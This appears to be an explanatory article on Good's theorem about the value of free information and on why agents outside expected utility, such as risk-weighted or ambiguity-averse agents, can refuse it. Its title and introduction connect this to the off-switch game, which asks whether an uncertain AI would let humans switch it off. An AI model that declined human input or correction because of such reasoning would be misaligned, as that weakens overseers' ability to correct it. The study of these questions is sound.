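# When decision makers outside expected utility refuse free information, and whether such an AI would wait for human input

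## What does Good's theorem say, and what does its proof assume?

Good's theorem is a result in decision theory that the British statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 in "On the Principle of Total Evidence". He proved that an agent that maximises expected utility never does worse, in expectation, by receiving free information before it chooses, and often does better. Information is free if getting it uses no resources and changes neither the available options nor the value of any outcome.

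Good's theorem applies to agents that maximize expected utility. Other agents can prefer to avoid free information, or even pay to avoid it. Some give bad outcomes more weight than expected utility does, and others dislike betting on unknown probabilities. This matters for AI safety because the off-switch game, a model of why a machine unsure of what humans want would let a person switch it off, relies on the value of information.

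Good was replying to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, whose example was a bet on a horse named Eclipse. Eclipse's probability of winning has one value given only that the champion jockey will ride, and another given that fact and many others. On the view of probability that Ayer was attacking, both values are correct, because each expresses how strongly some body of evidence supports the claim that Eclipse will win. Ayer asked why anyone should then prefer to bet on the second. Good answered that people use probabilities to make choices, and that choices based on more evidence have at least as high an expected utility (Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*).

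### States, acts and evidence

Good worked within the decision theory that the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1954. A state is a way the world might be that the agent does not control. An act assigns an outcome to each state. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and the agent's probabilities measure how strongly it believes that each state is the actual one. An act's expected utility is the average of its utilities across the states, weighted by the probability of each state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* summarizes the theory as the rule to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

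*Can free evidence be bad?*, by the philosophers Bradley and Steele (2016), describes a simple bet that has all of these parts. Urn X holds ten black marbles and urn Y holds ten white ones. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. The agent can bet on black, which wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white, or decline and stay at 0. The two states are urn X and urn Y, and the two acts are betting and declining. The expected utility of betting is ½ × 3 + ½ × (−1) = 1, so an agent that has to choose without more information will bet.

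Suppose the agent can first find out which urn the coin selected. The possible answers form a partition, a set of propositions exactly one of which is true. When the agent learns an answer E, it updates its probabilities by conditionalisation. Its new probability for any hypothesis H is its old probability for H and E together, divided by its old probability for E. This gives zero probability to the states that E rules out and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to one.

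### The inequality and its proof

Write p(E) for the probability of learning E, EU(A) for the expected utility of act A by the agent's present probabilities, and EU(A | E) for its expected utility after the agent has learned E. "Max" stands for the highest value among the available acts, and Σ for a sum over all the possible answers. Good's inequality is then:

Σ p(E) · max EU(A | E) ≥ max EU(A)

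The left side is the value of learning first and choosing afterwards. The right side is the value of choosing now.

For the proof, begin with the right side. Exactly one answer is true, so the expected utility of any act is the average of its expected utilities given each answer, weighted by how probable the answers are:

EU(A) = Σ p(E) · EU(A | E)

An agent that chooses now takes the act, A*, for which this average is highest, so choosing now is worth the maximum of the averages.

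If the agent first learns E, it then takes the act that is best given E. That act is worth at least as much, given E, as A*, because A* is still available. The same holds for every other answer. The value of learning first is the average of these best values, weighted by the probability of each answer, so it is at least as high as the same average for A*, which is the value of choosing now.

For the urn bet the whole argument fits into a small table, on the pattern that Bradley and Steele use for the general case.

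| | Urn X (probability ½) | Urn Y (probability ½) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on black | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best act in the column | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

If the agent chooses without learning the coin's result, it must pick one of the first two rows, and the better one averages 1. If it learns the result first, it can pick the better entry in each column, for an average of 1.5. The extra 0.5 is the average loss it avoids by declining when the coin selected urn Y.

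This gain is only in expectation. An agent that learns "urn Y" ends up with 0, less than the 1 it expected before it looked, and in other problems true evidence can lead an agent to choose the wrong act. Good's theorem rules out an agent that can foresee, before it looks, that looking will leave it worse off on average.

Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* shows that learning strictly increases expected value unless some single act is best whatever the agent learns. Suppose we change the urns so that X holds eight black and two white marbles, and Y the reverse. Betting is then worth 2.2 given X and −0.2 given Y. The agent would still decline on learning Y, so learning before choosing is worth 1.1, against 1 for choosing without learning. If the split is seven and three instead, betting is worth 1.8 given X and 0.2 given Y. The agent now bets either way, so learning the urn is worth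 nothing, although it tells the agent a good deal about the marble. Torsell states the condition as a difference in the set of best acts from one answer to the next, but if two acts tie after one answer and only one of them is best after the other, the sets differ and there is still no gain.

Ahmed and Salow give an analogy in *Don't Look Now*. A government that wants the highest total income can impose a single tax regime on the whole country or give each state the regime that suits it best. The second policy yields at least as much income in every state, and therefore in total. The states stand for the possible answers, and the single regime stands for an act chosen without learning the answer.

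A graph can also show why the information helps. Let b be the probability of a black marble. Betting is worth 4b − 1 and declining is worth 0, so the value of the better act stays at 0 until b reaches ¼, then rises in a straight line. This graph is convex, meaning that a line joining any two of its points never runs below it. Before learning, b is ½ and the better act is worth 1. Learning moves b to 0 or 1 with equal chance, so the expected value after learning is the height halfway along the line joining those two ends of the graph, which is 1.5. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, draws the general case this way and reports that Frank Ramsey made the same argument, with a diagram, in two unpublished pages from the 1920s.

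Others besides Ramsey anticipated Good. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a version about repeated bets in 1931, and Savage proved one in his 1954 book. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved a more general theorem on when one source of information is at least as useful as another to every expected-utility maximiser. Good's result is the special case where the poorer source reveals nothing. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) derives the non-negative value of new observations as a simple case of Blackwell's theorem, for an agent that acts over many steps. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) proves the inequality again and, in the context of AI alignment, interprets it to mean that a Bayesian agent, one that holds probabilities and updates them by conditionalising, trusts a better-informed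 version of itself.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof's largest assumption is that the agent maximises expected utility. The agent has one probability function and ranks acts by the probability-weighted average utility of their outcomes. The proof uses this in its first step, which splits the value of an act into a sum with one term for each possible answer. Rules that combine probabilities and utilities differently do not always allow this split.

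The agent must also be certain that it will conditionalise on what it learns and that it will then take the act that is best by its new probabilities. Skyrms illustrates these two requirements with a prisoner who firmly believes that a worm in his brain will soon make him conditionalise on the opposite of whatever he observes, and with a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst act available. The theorem does not cover someone who will in fact update perfectly but is not sure of it. It also does not cover someone deciding whether another person should learn more before that person chooses, a limit that Neth notes Good pointed out in 1974.

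The proof also assumes that the information is free, which requires more than the absence of fees and delay. If a friend offers to reveal the end of a novel, Bradley and Steele do not count the offer as free, even though the friend charges nothing, because knowing the end spoils the reading and so changes the utility of an outcome. Gathering the information must also leave the options available. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, but lights it beforehand to check that it is dry and so can't use it when the moment comes.

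The proof assumes that states are independent of acts. This holds in the urn bet, where the marble is black or white whatever the agent does, but it can fail in Newcomb's problem. There, a good predictor has put a million dollars in an opaque box only if she foresaw that the agent would take that box alone and leave a visible thousand dollars beside it. Suppose she also offers to let the agent look inside before choosing, and predicts just as well for people who get this offer. Evidential decision theory ranks an act by how good the news would be that one is going to perform it. Skyrms points out that an agent following this theory will presumably refuse to look, because after looking it would take both boxes whatever it saw, which is evidence that the opaque box is empty.

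Skyrms argues that the theorem survives in causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* disputes this with a case in which a predictor foresees whether the agent will look out of the window to check for rain. If she expected it to look, she put 1 in a black box and nothing in a white one. If she expected it not to look, she put 2 in the white box and nothing in the black. The agent thinks the two predictions equally likely. If it does not look, it takes the white box, worth 1 on average. If it looks, it becomes confident that she foresaw this and switches to the black box, which it values at 0.5 before looking. The weather is irrelevant, but the act of looking gives the agent evidence about what is in the boxes, so the independence assumption has to cover the act of inquiry as well as the final choice.

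Finally, the possible pieces of evidence must form a partition. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock face with sixty unmarked positions, on which an observer can locate the hand only to within one position. When the hand is at 53, the observer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. When it is at 52, the observer learns that it is at 51, 52 or 53. These pieces of evidence overlap, so they do not form a partition. Two bets are on sale at 60 cents each; one pays a dollar if the position is odd, the other if it is even. Without looking, the observer buys neither. If the observer looks when the hand is at 53, two of the three possible positions are even, so the observer buys the bet on even and loses. Whenever the hand is at an even position, the observer buys the bet on odd and loses, so looking guarantees a loss of 60 cents. The example depends on the view that a person can have perceptual evidence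 without knowing exactly what that evidence is. Many philosophers would deny this, and Ahmed and Salow claim only that the matter is far from obvious.

### Refusals within expected utility

Several of these failures affect agents that still rank every act by expected utility. In Neth's example, Ann can bet on the second toss of a coin of unknown bias, and may see the first toss before she decides. If she sees it, she should think the second toss ⅔ likely to land the same way, which makes a small bet (win 1 or lose 1) worth ⅓. But she gives some probability ε to overreacting and taking a reckless bet (win 2 or lose 10), which is worth −2 at the proper odds. Seeing the toss is then worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is less than the 0 she gets by not looking if ε exceeds 1/7. Her doubt is enough to make her refuse, even if she would never in fact overreact, and Neth adds that AI agents may malfunction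 too. The theorem can also fail for infinite partitions. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists countable additivity among its requirements, which means that the probability that one of an infinite series of mutually exclusive events occurs must equal the sum of their separate probabilities. Without it, the expected utility of an act can differ from its average over the possible answers, and the first step of the proof fails. An agent may also refuse information when its acts are correlated with states, as in Newcomb's problem. In all these cases, the refusal disappears when the missing condition is restored. Ann, for example, would look if she were certain that she would conditionalise. An agent that does not maximise expected utility can refuse even when every other condition holds.

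### Independence, the sure-thing principle and backward induction

Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts obey a few conditions, it chooses as an expected-utility maximiser would, for some assignment of probabilities and utilities, even if it never calculates anything. The condition that matters most for free information is the independence axiom. If one lottery is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed in the same proportion with any third lottery. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.

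When the probabilities are not given, the sure-thing principle plays the same role. Under this principle, one compares two acts by ignoring the states in which they have identical consequences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* explains. An expected-utility maximiser obeys the principle because those states contribute the same amount to both acts' expected utilities and so cancel out.

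The urn bet, drawn as a decision tree, shows what this has to do with learning.

```
Choice 1
|
|-- do not learn --> Choice 2:  bet = 1   (taken)
|                               decline = 0
|
|-- learn
     |
     |-- urn X (1/2) --> Choice 3:  bet = 3   (taken)
     |                              decline = 0
     |
     |-- urn Y (1/2) --> Choice 4:  bet = -1
                                    decline = 0   (taken)
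```

An agent using backward induction, which decision theorists also call sophisticated choice, solves such a tree from its far end. It works out what it will prefer at choices 2, 3 and 4, treats those choices as fixed, and then compares the branches at choice 1. Learning leads to 3 or 0 with equal chance, which is worth 1.5, while not learning leads to the blind bet, which is worth 1.

At choice 1, learning amounts to adopting the plan "bet if X, decline if Y", and not learning amounts to adopting "bet either way". Under both plans the agent bets if the coin selected X, so by the sure-thing principle it can ignore that case and compare the plans on Y alone, where declining gets 0 and betting gets −1. It will make the same comparison if it reaches choice 4, so it will carry out the plan it prefers at the start.

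Without the sure-thing principle, this agreement is not guaranteed. Any sensible rule would handle a certain loss of 1 correctly. But when the later choice is itself a gamble, an agent may judge at the outset that "bet either way" is the better plan while foreseeing that it will decline if it learns Y. Reasoning by backward induction, it then treats learning as equivalent to the plan it likes less. In *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye credits Peter Wakker (1988) with the general argument that such an agent will turn down free information.

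## Why does giving up the independence axiom lead to refusing free information?

Wakker's *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* (1988) shows how to turn any violation of the independence axiom into a choice in which the agent declines free information. The result therefore applies to every theory that gives up the axiom.

### Wakker's decision tree

Let A, B and F be three lotteries, with any prizes, where the agent prefers B to A. The agent picks A or B, and a die decides whether it plays its pick or F. "A-or-F" gives it A on a six and F otherwise. "B-or-F" gives it B on a six and F otherwise. Independence requires the agent to prefer B-or-F, because it prefers B to A and the two gambles are otherwise the same. Suppose it prefers A-or-F instead.

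Wakker then puts one more choice at the front. Before choosing, the agent may hear whether the die shows a six, at no charge.

```
Node 1: hear the throw first?
|
|-- no  --> Node 2:  A-or-F   (taken)
|                    B-or-F
|
|-- yes
     |
     |-- six (1/6)     --> Node 3:  A
     |                              B   (taken)
     |
     |-- not six (5/6) --> F, with nothing to choose
```

At node 2 the agent does not know the throw, and it chooses A-or-F. At node 3 it knows that the die shows a six, which rules out F, and it chooses B over A. If the die shows anything else, it plays F and has no decision to make.

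At node 1, the agent chooses whether to hear the throw. If it hears, it will end up with B on a six and F otherwise, which is B-or-F. If it doesn't, it will end up with A-or-F. It prefers A-or-F, so it declines to hear the throw. An agent that obeys independence would take B-or-F at node 2 and B at node 3, so it would get B-or-F either way and would not mind hearing the throw.

Any violation of independence fits this pattern once the lotteries have the right labels, except when the agent is indifferent in one of the two comparisons. Wakker says those cases work the same way but are more tedious to write out. He therefore concludes that an agent that never declines free information must satisfy independence, which is the converse of Good's theorem. Wakker assumes that the agent can compare any two lotteries and that its preferences are transitive and continuous. Continuity means that a small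 enough chance of something terrible never overturns a strict preference. Under these assumptions, independence is equivalent to maximising expected utility. So among agents that meet them and reason by backward induction, only expected-utility maximisers accept free information in every decision problem.

For each violation of independence, the theorem gives one decision problem in which the agent prefers not to know. The same agent may welcome information in nearly every other problem, so the theorem doesn't show how often such agents refuse it. Wakker works with known probabilities, but he notes that the argument carries over directly to the sure-thing principle.

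### Why the argument does not assume dynamic consistency

Defenders of independence had already made a similar argument. They claimed that it should not matter whether the agent or the die moves first, because the agent has the same two strategies in either order. Since the agent would choose B after a six, they concluded that it should also choose B-or-F beforehand. But the strategies are not the same in both orders, because "hear the throw, then take A on a six" is a real option only if the agent will stick to it at node 3, and this agent won't.

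Counting that strategy as available assumes dynamic consistency, which means that an agent never prefers in advance a plan that it knows it will not follow. Wakker cites work by Edi Karni and Zvi Safra showing that dynamic consistency is more or less equivalent to independence, so an argument for independence that relied on dynamic consistency would come close to assuming its conclusion.

Wakker makes only the weaker assumption that the agent takes B at node 3 because it prefers B at that moment, and that it can predict this at node 1. It need not approve of that choice in advance. At node 1 it may well wish it could commit to A, but it can't. Its next best option is not to hear the result of the throw, because it then gets A-or-F, the plan it would have abandoned after hearing a six. An agent that could commit to A could hear the result, still take A after a six, and lose nothing.

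The argument also assumes that the information changes only what the agent knows. People turn down information because they fear bad news, want to avoid responsibility or dislike the effort of taking it in. Wakker would include such motives in the description of the outcomes. He also rules out any taste for simpler problems, since an agent that has heard the throw has fewer cases to think through and might like hearing it for that reason alone. He admits that this can look circular, because a defender of the theorem can always say that an apparent counterexample violates a background condition. He suggests that one may then read the paper as a proposal about how to set up decision theory. The worry is serious for anyone who wants to infer violations of independence from the way people avoid news, but it does not affect a calculation in which the utilities and the decision rule are given.

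### Risk-weighted expected utility

To show the refusal with numbers, we need a specific theory that violates independence. The economist John Quiggin proposed one, now called rank-dependent utility, in 1982. In her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Lara Buchak defended a version of it, called risk-weighted expected utility, as an account of rational choice.

The theory starts from an unusual way of writing ordinary expected utility, which *Buchak on risk and rationality* sets out with an example. An act has a 30% chance of a utility of 3, a 30% chance of 5 and a 40% chance of 6. The weighted average is 4.8. We can also get there by starting from the worst outcome and adding improvements. The agent is certain of at least 3. It has a 70% chance of at least 5, which is 2 better, and a 40% chance of 6, which is 1 better again:

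3 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 4.8

Buchak's agent does the same sum, but first passes each of these probabilities through a function r, which describes its attitude to risk. List the utilities of an act from worst to best as u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. Its risk-weighted expected utility is then:

u₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ) · (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃ + … + pₙ) · (u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ) · (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

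The function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(x) = x, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(x) = x², Buchak's usual example, the chance of at least 5 counts as 0.49 instead of 0.7, and the chance of 6 counts as 0.16 instead of 0.4. The act is then worth 3 + 0.98 + 0.16 = 4.14. The worst outcome counts in full and the improvements count for less, so the agent is cautious. If r(x) = √x, the improvements count for more, so the act is worth about 5.3 and the agent seeks risk.

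Expected utility theory can explain caution by the fact that a second thousand dollars may be worth less to someone than the first. Buchak's r is a separate source of caution. Ahmed's review of Buchak's book, also titled *Risk and Rationality*, considers an agent who values every dollar equally and is offered a fair coin toss to win or lose $1. With r(x) = x², the toss is worth −1 + 0.25 × 2 = −0.5, so the agent would pay up to 50 cents to avoid it. Adding 67 cents to the losing outcome would make the toss acceptable, but it would take $2 added to the winning outcome to do the same, because the worse outcome carries three quarters of the weight even though both are equally likely.

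The weight of an outcome therefore depends on where it ranks among the other outcomes of the same act. The theory violates the sure-thing principle because changing the outcomes that two acts share in some states can change the rank, and so the weight, of their outcomes in the other states.

### The Allais case in numbers

The economist Maurice Allais described the best-known violation of independence in 1953. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, use a version with small prizes and a hundred equally likely tickets. The agent holds one ticket but does not know its number. The last two columns of the table assume that utility equals money, and the risk-weighted values use r(x) = x².

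| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 | Expected utility | Risk-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| L2 | 0 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,090 | 990.1 |
| L3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 110 | 12.1 |
| L4 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 200 | 20 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2 and also L4 to L3. L1 is safe, which seems valuable, whereas L3 is nearly as likely as L4 to pay nothing. No expected-utility maximiser can have both preferences, however it values money. L1 and L2 pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do L3 and L4, so only the first eleven tickets can decide each choice. On those tickets L1 matches L3 and L2 matches L4, so a maximiser that prefers L1 to L2 must also prefer L3 to L4.

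The risk-weighted agent does have both preferences. L2 offers a 99% chance of at least 1,000 and a 10% chance of 1,000 more:

L2 = 0 + 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000 = 980.1 + 10 = 990.1

This is less than the certain 1,000 from L1. For the other pair, L3 has a value of 0.11² × 1,000 = 12.1 and L4 has a value of 0.10² × 2,000 = 20.

Now let the agent, faced with L1 and L2, find out whether its ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is not, both lotteries pay 1,000 and the choice does not matter. If it is, L1 still pays 1,000 for certain, but L2 now has a 10 in 11 chance of paying 2,000:

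L2, given tickets 1 to 11 = (10/11)² × 2,000 ≈ 1,653

So the agent would switch to L2, and it can foresee this. If it finds out the range, it will end up with L2's payoffs on every ticket, and it now values that prospect at 990.1. It values L1, which it would keep if it didn't find out, at 1,000, so it will pay up to 9.9 not to be told.

In Wakker's terms, A is a certain 1,000, B is a 10 in 11 chance of 2,000, and F is another certain 1,000. The event is holding one of the first eleven tickets, which leads to A or B instead of F.

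If this agent were offered L3 and L4 instead, it would take L4 with or without the information, so it would have no reason to refuse the information. But Campbell-Moore and Salow explain why the information must change one of the two choices for any agent with Allais's preferences. Once the agent knows that its ticket is among the first eleven, choosing between L1 and L2 is the same as choosing between L3 and L4, so it must pick either L1 and L3 or L2 and L4. Without the information it picks L1 and L4, so it will switch in one of the choices. An agent with a different r might switch from L4 to L3, and would then refuse the information when offered those two. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew 2024) lists rank-dependent utility, Buchak's theory and a more recent rival called weighted-linear utility as theories that allow these preferences, and according to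 which evidence is therefore not always worth having.

The reversal is starker if, as Ahmed suggests, we add a dollar to the riskier act in the state where the two acts pay the same. Here, that means L2 pays 1,001 on tickets 12 to 100. Before learning anything, the agent values L2 at about 991 and still prefers L1. If it learns that its ticket is among the first eleven, it prefers L2, and if it learns that the ticket is not, it also prefers L2, by a dollar. Yet it pays to avoid learning which is true. Buchak accepts this consequence, and Ahmed counts it against her theory.

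The figure of 990.1, like Wakker's argument, also depends on the agent judging "learn, then choose" by the overall chances of the final payoffs, regardless of the stages in which it discovers them. If the agent instead valued each branch separately and then combined the results, it would enter about 1,653 for the first eleven tickets and 1,000 for the rest. That comes to 1,000 + 0.11² × 653, or about 1,008, so it would want to learn. But valuing gambles in stages doesn't always make an agent want information. Dillenberger (2008), in *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior*, studies agents that always prefer to have a gamble settled in one go. He proves that this preference is equivalent to the kind of preferences that Allais-type experiments reveal. Such an agent dislikes a partial hint even when it has no decision to make, whereas Wakker's agent dislikes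 a hint only because of what the hint will lead it to choose.

### Evidence that misleads

Buchak's answer is that an agent can trust its own reasoning and still object to what it will choose with more knowledge, because true evidence can mislead. Pettigrew gives a simple example. The weather is equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy. Staying in is worth 8, and going out is worth 14 if it is sunny, 6 if it is windy and 1 if it is rainy. Going out is worth 7 on average, so the agent stays in. If it learns that there is no rain, going out is worth 10 on average, so it goes out. If the day is in fact windy, it gets 6 instead of the 8 it would have had by staying in, even though what it learned was true and it reasoned correctly.

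An expected-utility maximiser faces this danger too, but the possible gains always make up for it. Here, a one in three chance of losing 2 comes with a one in three chance of gaining 6. Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, argues that for some agents the gains do not make up for the risk, and that it can then be rational not to look.

In the Allais example, learning the range leaves the agent 1,000 worse off than keeping L1 if it holds ticket 1, and 1,000 better off if it holds one of tickets 2 to 11. The gain is ten times as likely as the loss. But with r(x) = x², the 10% chance of the gain gets a weight of 0.10² = 0.01, and the 1% chance of the loss gets a weight of 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199. The agent therefore values the possible gain at 10 and the possible loss at 19.9, and it will give up the difference, 9.9, to avoid learning the range.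 Once it has learned that its ticket is among the first eleven, the loss has a weight of about 0.17 and the gain about 0.83, so the gamble is very attractive to it. The agent's attitude to risk and the relative odds of gain and loss are the same as before. The weights change because these two outcomes now make up the whole gamble, whereas before they were small chances at the top and bottom of the ranking, with a large chance of a safe outcome between them.

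The same agent welcomes information that cannot mislead it, as the diagnosis predicts. Suppose it can ask whether it holds ticket 1. If so, it keeps L1 and gets 1,000. If not, it takes L2, which can no longer pay less than 1,000. The plan is worth 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000 = 1,010, so the agent would pay up to 10 for this answer. Both questions are yes-or-no and about the same ticket, but "yes, it is one of the first eleven" can lead the agent into an act that turns out worse.

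Kinney and Bright, in *Risk Aversion and Elite-Group Ignorance*, work through a case with less artificial evidence. John, who is white, can buy a train ticket for $50 or travel free on his roommate's pass, but he will be fined $250 if a conductor examines the pass closely. He thinks there is a 20% chance that the checks are biased in favour of white passengers. If they are, his chance of a close check is 10%, and if not, it is 50%. He would buy the ticket if he learned nothing more, or if he learned that the checks are unbiased. If he learned that they are biased, using the pass would cost him $25 on average, and as an expected-utility maximiser he would use it. Finding out is therefore worth $5 to him, since it gives him a 20% chance of saving an average of $25.

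Now give John r(x) = x². If he learns of a bias, he values using the pass at −250 + 0.9² × 250 = −47.5, just better than paying $50, so he still uses it. But look at the plan as a whole before he learns anything. He has a 2% chance of losing $250, an 80% chance of losing $50 and an 18% chance of losing nothing:

−250 + 0.98² × 200 + 0.18² × 50 = −56.3

Buying the ticket without asking costs $50, so John would pay up to $6.30 not to find out. Kinney and Bright suggest this could explain why members of privileged groups stay ignorant of their advantages, but say that more empirical evidence is needed to show that it does.

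John refuses the information only when he is moderately cautious. If we replace r(x) = x² with r(x) = xᵏ and keep all the other figures, he wants to know when k is below about 1.3. When k is above about 2.1, he would buy the ticket even after learning of a bias, so the information is useless to him but he has no reason to avoid it. Between those values he pays not to know, because he is cautious enough to dislike the gamble in advance but not cautious enough to turn it down later. Similarly, Campbell-Moore and Salow report Buchak's observation that agents refuse evidence when it is informative enough to change what they do, but not so decisive that it removes the risk of a mistake.

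### Avoiding evidence for the sake of accuracy

These agents want money, and ignorance helps them get it with a level of risk they prefer. Buchak suggested that avoiding evidence might still be a fault in them as inquirers, even where it serves their practical goals. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue against this suggestion that, if Buchak's kind of caution about risk is rational, even an agent that cares only about having accurate beliefs can do better, by its own standards, by not looking at the evidence.

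Their agent has a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, in a single proposition X. Its credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if X is true, and to 0 if X is false. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is minus the square of the credence's distance from 1 or 0 respectively. A measure is strictly proper if every agent, judging by its own credence, expects that credence to be more accurate than any other. In 1997, the philosopher Graham Oddie proved an analogue of Good's theorem for an agent that maximises expected accuracy. He showed that relevant evidence always raises the expected accuracy of the agent's credence if the measure is strictly proper.

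The Brier score passes this test for agents that judge credences by expected accuracy, but fails for an agent with r(x) = x². Such an agent, with a credence of 0.65 in X, would rate a credence of 0.5 above its own, because 0.5 avoids the worst scores. Campbell-Moore and Salow think that a rational agent should not rate another credence above its own. They therefore match the measure to the agent's attitude to risk, so that its own credence always has the best risk-weighted expected score. For r(x) = x², one suitable measure divides the Brier score of a credence x by the larger of x and 1 − x.

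In their example, the agent has a credence of 0.65 in X. It can find out whether E is true, and E is equally likely to be true or false. Its credence in X will rise to 0.7 if it learns that E is true and fall to 0.6 if it learns that E is false. The table gives the accuracy of its credence in each case, by the adjusted measure.

| | E true, X false | E false, X false | E false, X true | E true, X true |
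|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Look | −0.700 | −0.600 | −0.267 | −0.129 |
| Do not look | −0.650 | −0.650 | −0.188 | −0.188 |

Looking moves the agent towards the truth in the second and fourth columns of figures and away from it in the other two. With r(x) = x², looking has a risk-weighted value of −0.470 and not looking has −0.455, so the agent prefers not to look. An agent that went by expected Brier score would prefer to look, because looking raises that score slightly, from −0.2275 to −0.225.

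The general theorem covers every differentiable r that gives each chance strictly between 0 and 1 less than its full weight. For each such r, there is a case of this kind in which not looking has the higher risk-weighted accuracy on every measure that meets the theorem's conditions. The measure must be matched to r, but the other conditions are mild. Moving a credence towards the truth must never lower its score, and the measure must treat truth and falsehood symmetrically. Practical refusals need evidence strong enough to change an act, but weak evidence is enough here because any relevant evidence changes the credence. In fact, the failures occur when the evidence is not too decisive.

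Five assumptions link the theorem to the claim about inquiry. First, agents ought, as inquirers, to pursue epistemic value, the kind of value beliefs have as beliefs. Second, cautious agents ought to pursue it by risk-weighted expectation. Third, the value of gathering evidence lies in the accuracy of the resulting credences. Fourth, the accuracy measure must make the agent's own credence its unique best bet. Fifth, the agent expects to conditionalise. Campbell-Moore and Salow can relax the fifth considerably, since the proof also works for other ways of updating that change smoothly with the agent's starting credences and respond to relevant evidence in roughly the usual direction.

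The requirement on the measure is harder to accept. Campbell-Moore and Salow cite a result by Pettigrew that for many pairs of risk functions, including x and x², no single measure meets it for both. Two agents with identical credences about the same facts may then differ in how accurate they are, merely because one is more cautious. Campbell-Moore and Salow concede that this fits poorly with a theory that appeals partly because it separates attitudes to risk from what the agent values. They also consider a weaker requirement, on which other credences may tie with the agent's own but not beat it. A cautious agent is then still not always obliged to look. But on several ways of defining the obligation, a risk-neutral agent isn't always obliged to look either, and in those cases the contrast between them weakens or disappears.

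Another solution is to let inquirers do whatever at least one reasonable attitude to risk recommends. Since neutrality about risk is surely reasonable, looking at the evidence would always be permitted. The result is therefore a problem mainly for those who think that cautious inquirers must judge evidence by their own caution. Campbell-Moore and Salow leave open whether to accept that avoiding evidence can be good inquiry or to give up the claim that this sort of caution is rational.

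### Ranking sources of information

In Blackwell's theorem, which generalises Good's, one source of information is more informative than another if adding random noise to its reports could reproduce the other's. The more informative source is at least as good for every expected-utility maximiser, so we can call one medical test or weather service better than another without asking who will use it or for what.

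Safra and Sulganik (1995), in *On the Nonexistence of Blackwell's Theorem-Type Results with General Preference Relations*, examine how far this ranking fails outside expected utility. They show that for many types of added information, some decision maker will reject it, whereas Wakker starts with an agent and constructs a decision in which it refuses to learn. Safra and Sulganik also describe conditions under which information keeps its value.

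In a small example, the Allais agent is choosing between L1 and L2. Each source in the table is at least as informative as the one above it.

| What the agent learns before choosing | Value to an expected-utility maximiser | Value with r(x) = x² |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,090 | 1,000 |
| Whether the ticket is one of the first eleven | 1,090 | 990.1 |
| The exact number | 1,100 | 1,010 |

As the information becomes more precise, its value to the risk-weighted agent falls and then rises, whereas its value to the expected-utility maximiser never falls. The risk-weighted agent would pay up to 9.9 to avoid hearing the range and up to 10 to hear the number, although the number reveals the range. Edward Schlee showed that perfect information, such as the exact number, does not harm rank-dependent agents. A partial report can, so anyone choosing a source for this agent would have to know its attitude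 to risk and the decision it faces, as well as how informative the source is.

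## Why can an ambiguity-averse agent prefer not to know?

Buchak's agent knows the probabilities but weights them unusually. An agent can also refuse free information because it does not know the probabilities and dislikes betting without them. Economists call this dislike ambiguity aversion.

### Ellsberg's urn

The economist Daniel Ellsberg described the standard example in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and the agent wins a prize worth 1 if it bet on the ball's colour.

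| Bet wins on | Lowest possible chance | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Most people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer betting on black or yellow to betting on red or yellow. Both times they pick the bet whose chance of winning they know. If the ball is yellow, the first two bets lose and the last two win. Under the sure-thing principle, the agent should therefore ignore yellow, which turns both choices into red against black. No single probability for black fits both preferences, because the first requires it to be below red's probability of 1/3 and the second requires it to be above.

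Economists disagree about what these choices reveal. Chen, in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, points out that in typical experiments somebody else knows what is in the urn, and people may sensibly avoid betting when they know less. When Chen removed this imbalance but kept the probabilities unknown, subjects preferred the ambiguous bet. This matters for explaining human behaviour, but we can still ask what an agent that really is averse to ambiguity would do.

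Such an agent needs a way to represent a probability it doesn't know. It can keep every probability function it takes seriously, which gives it a set of priors. For Ellsberg's urn, the set has one prior for each possible number of black balls. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave an axiomatic basis for a rule that uses such a set, maximin expected utility. The agent works out an act's expected utility by each prior in turn, takes the lowest figure as the value of the act, and chooses the act with the highest value:

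value of act A = lowest EU(A) over all priors in the set

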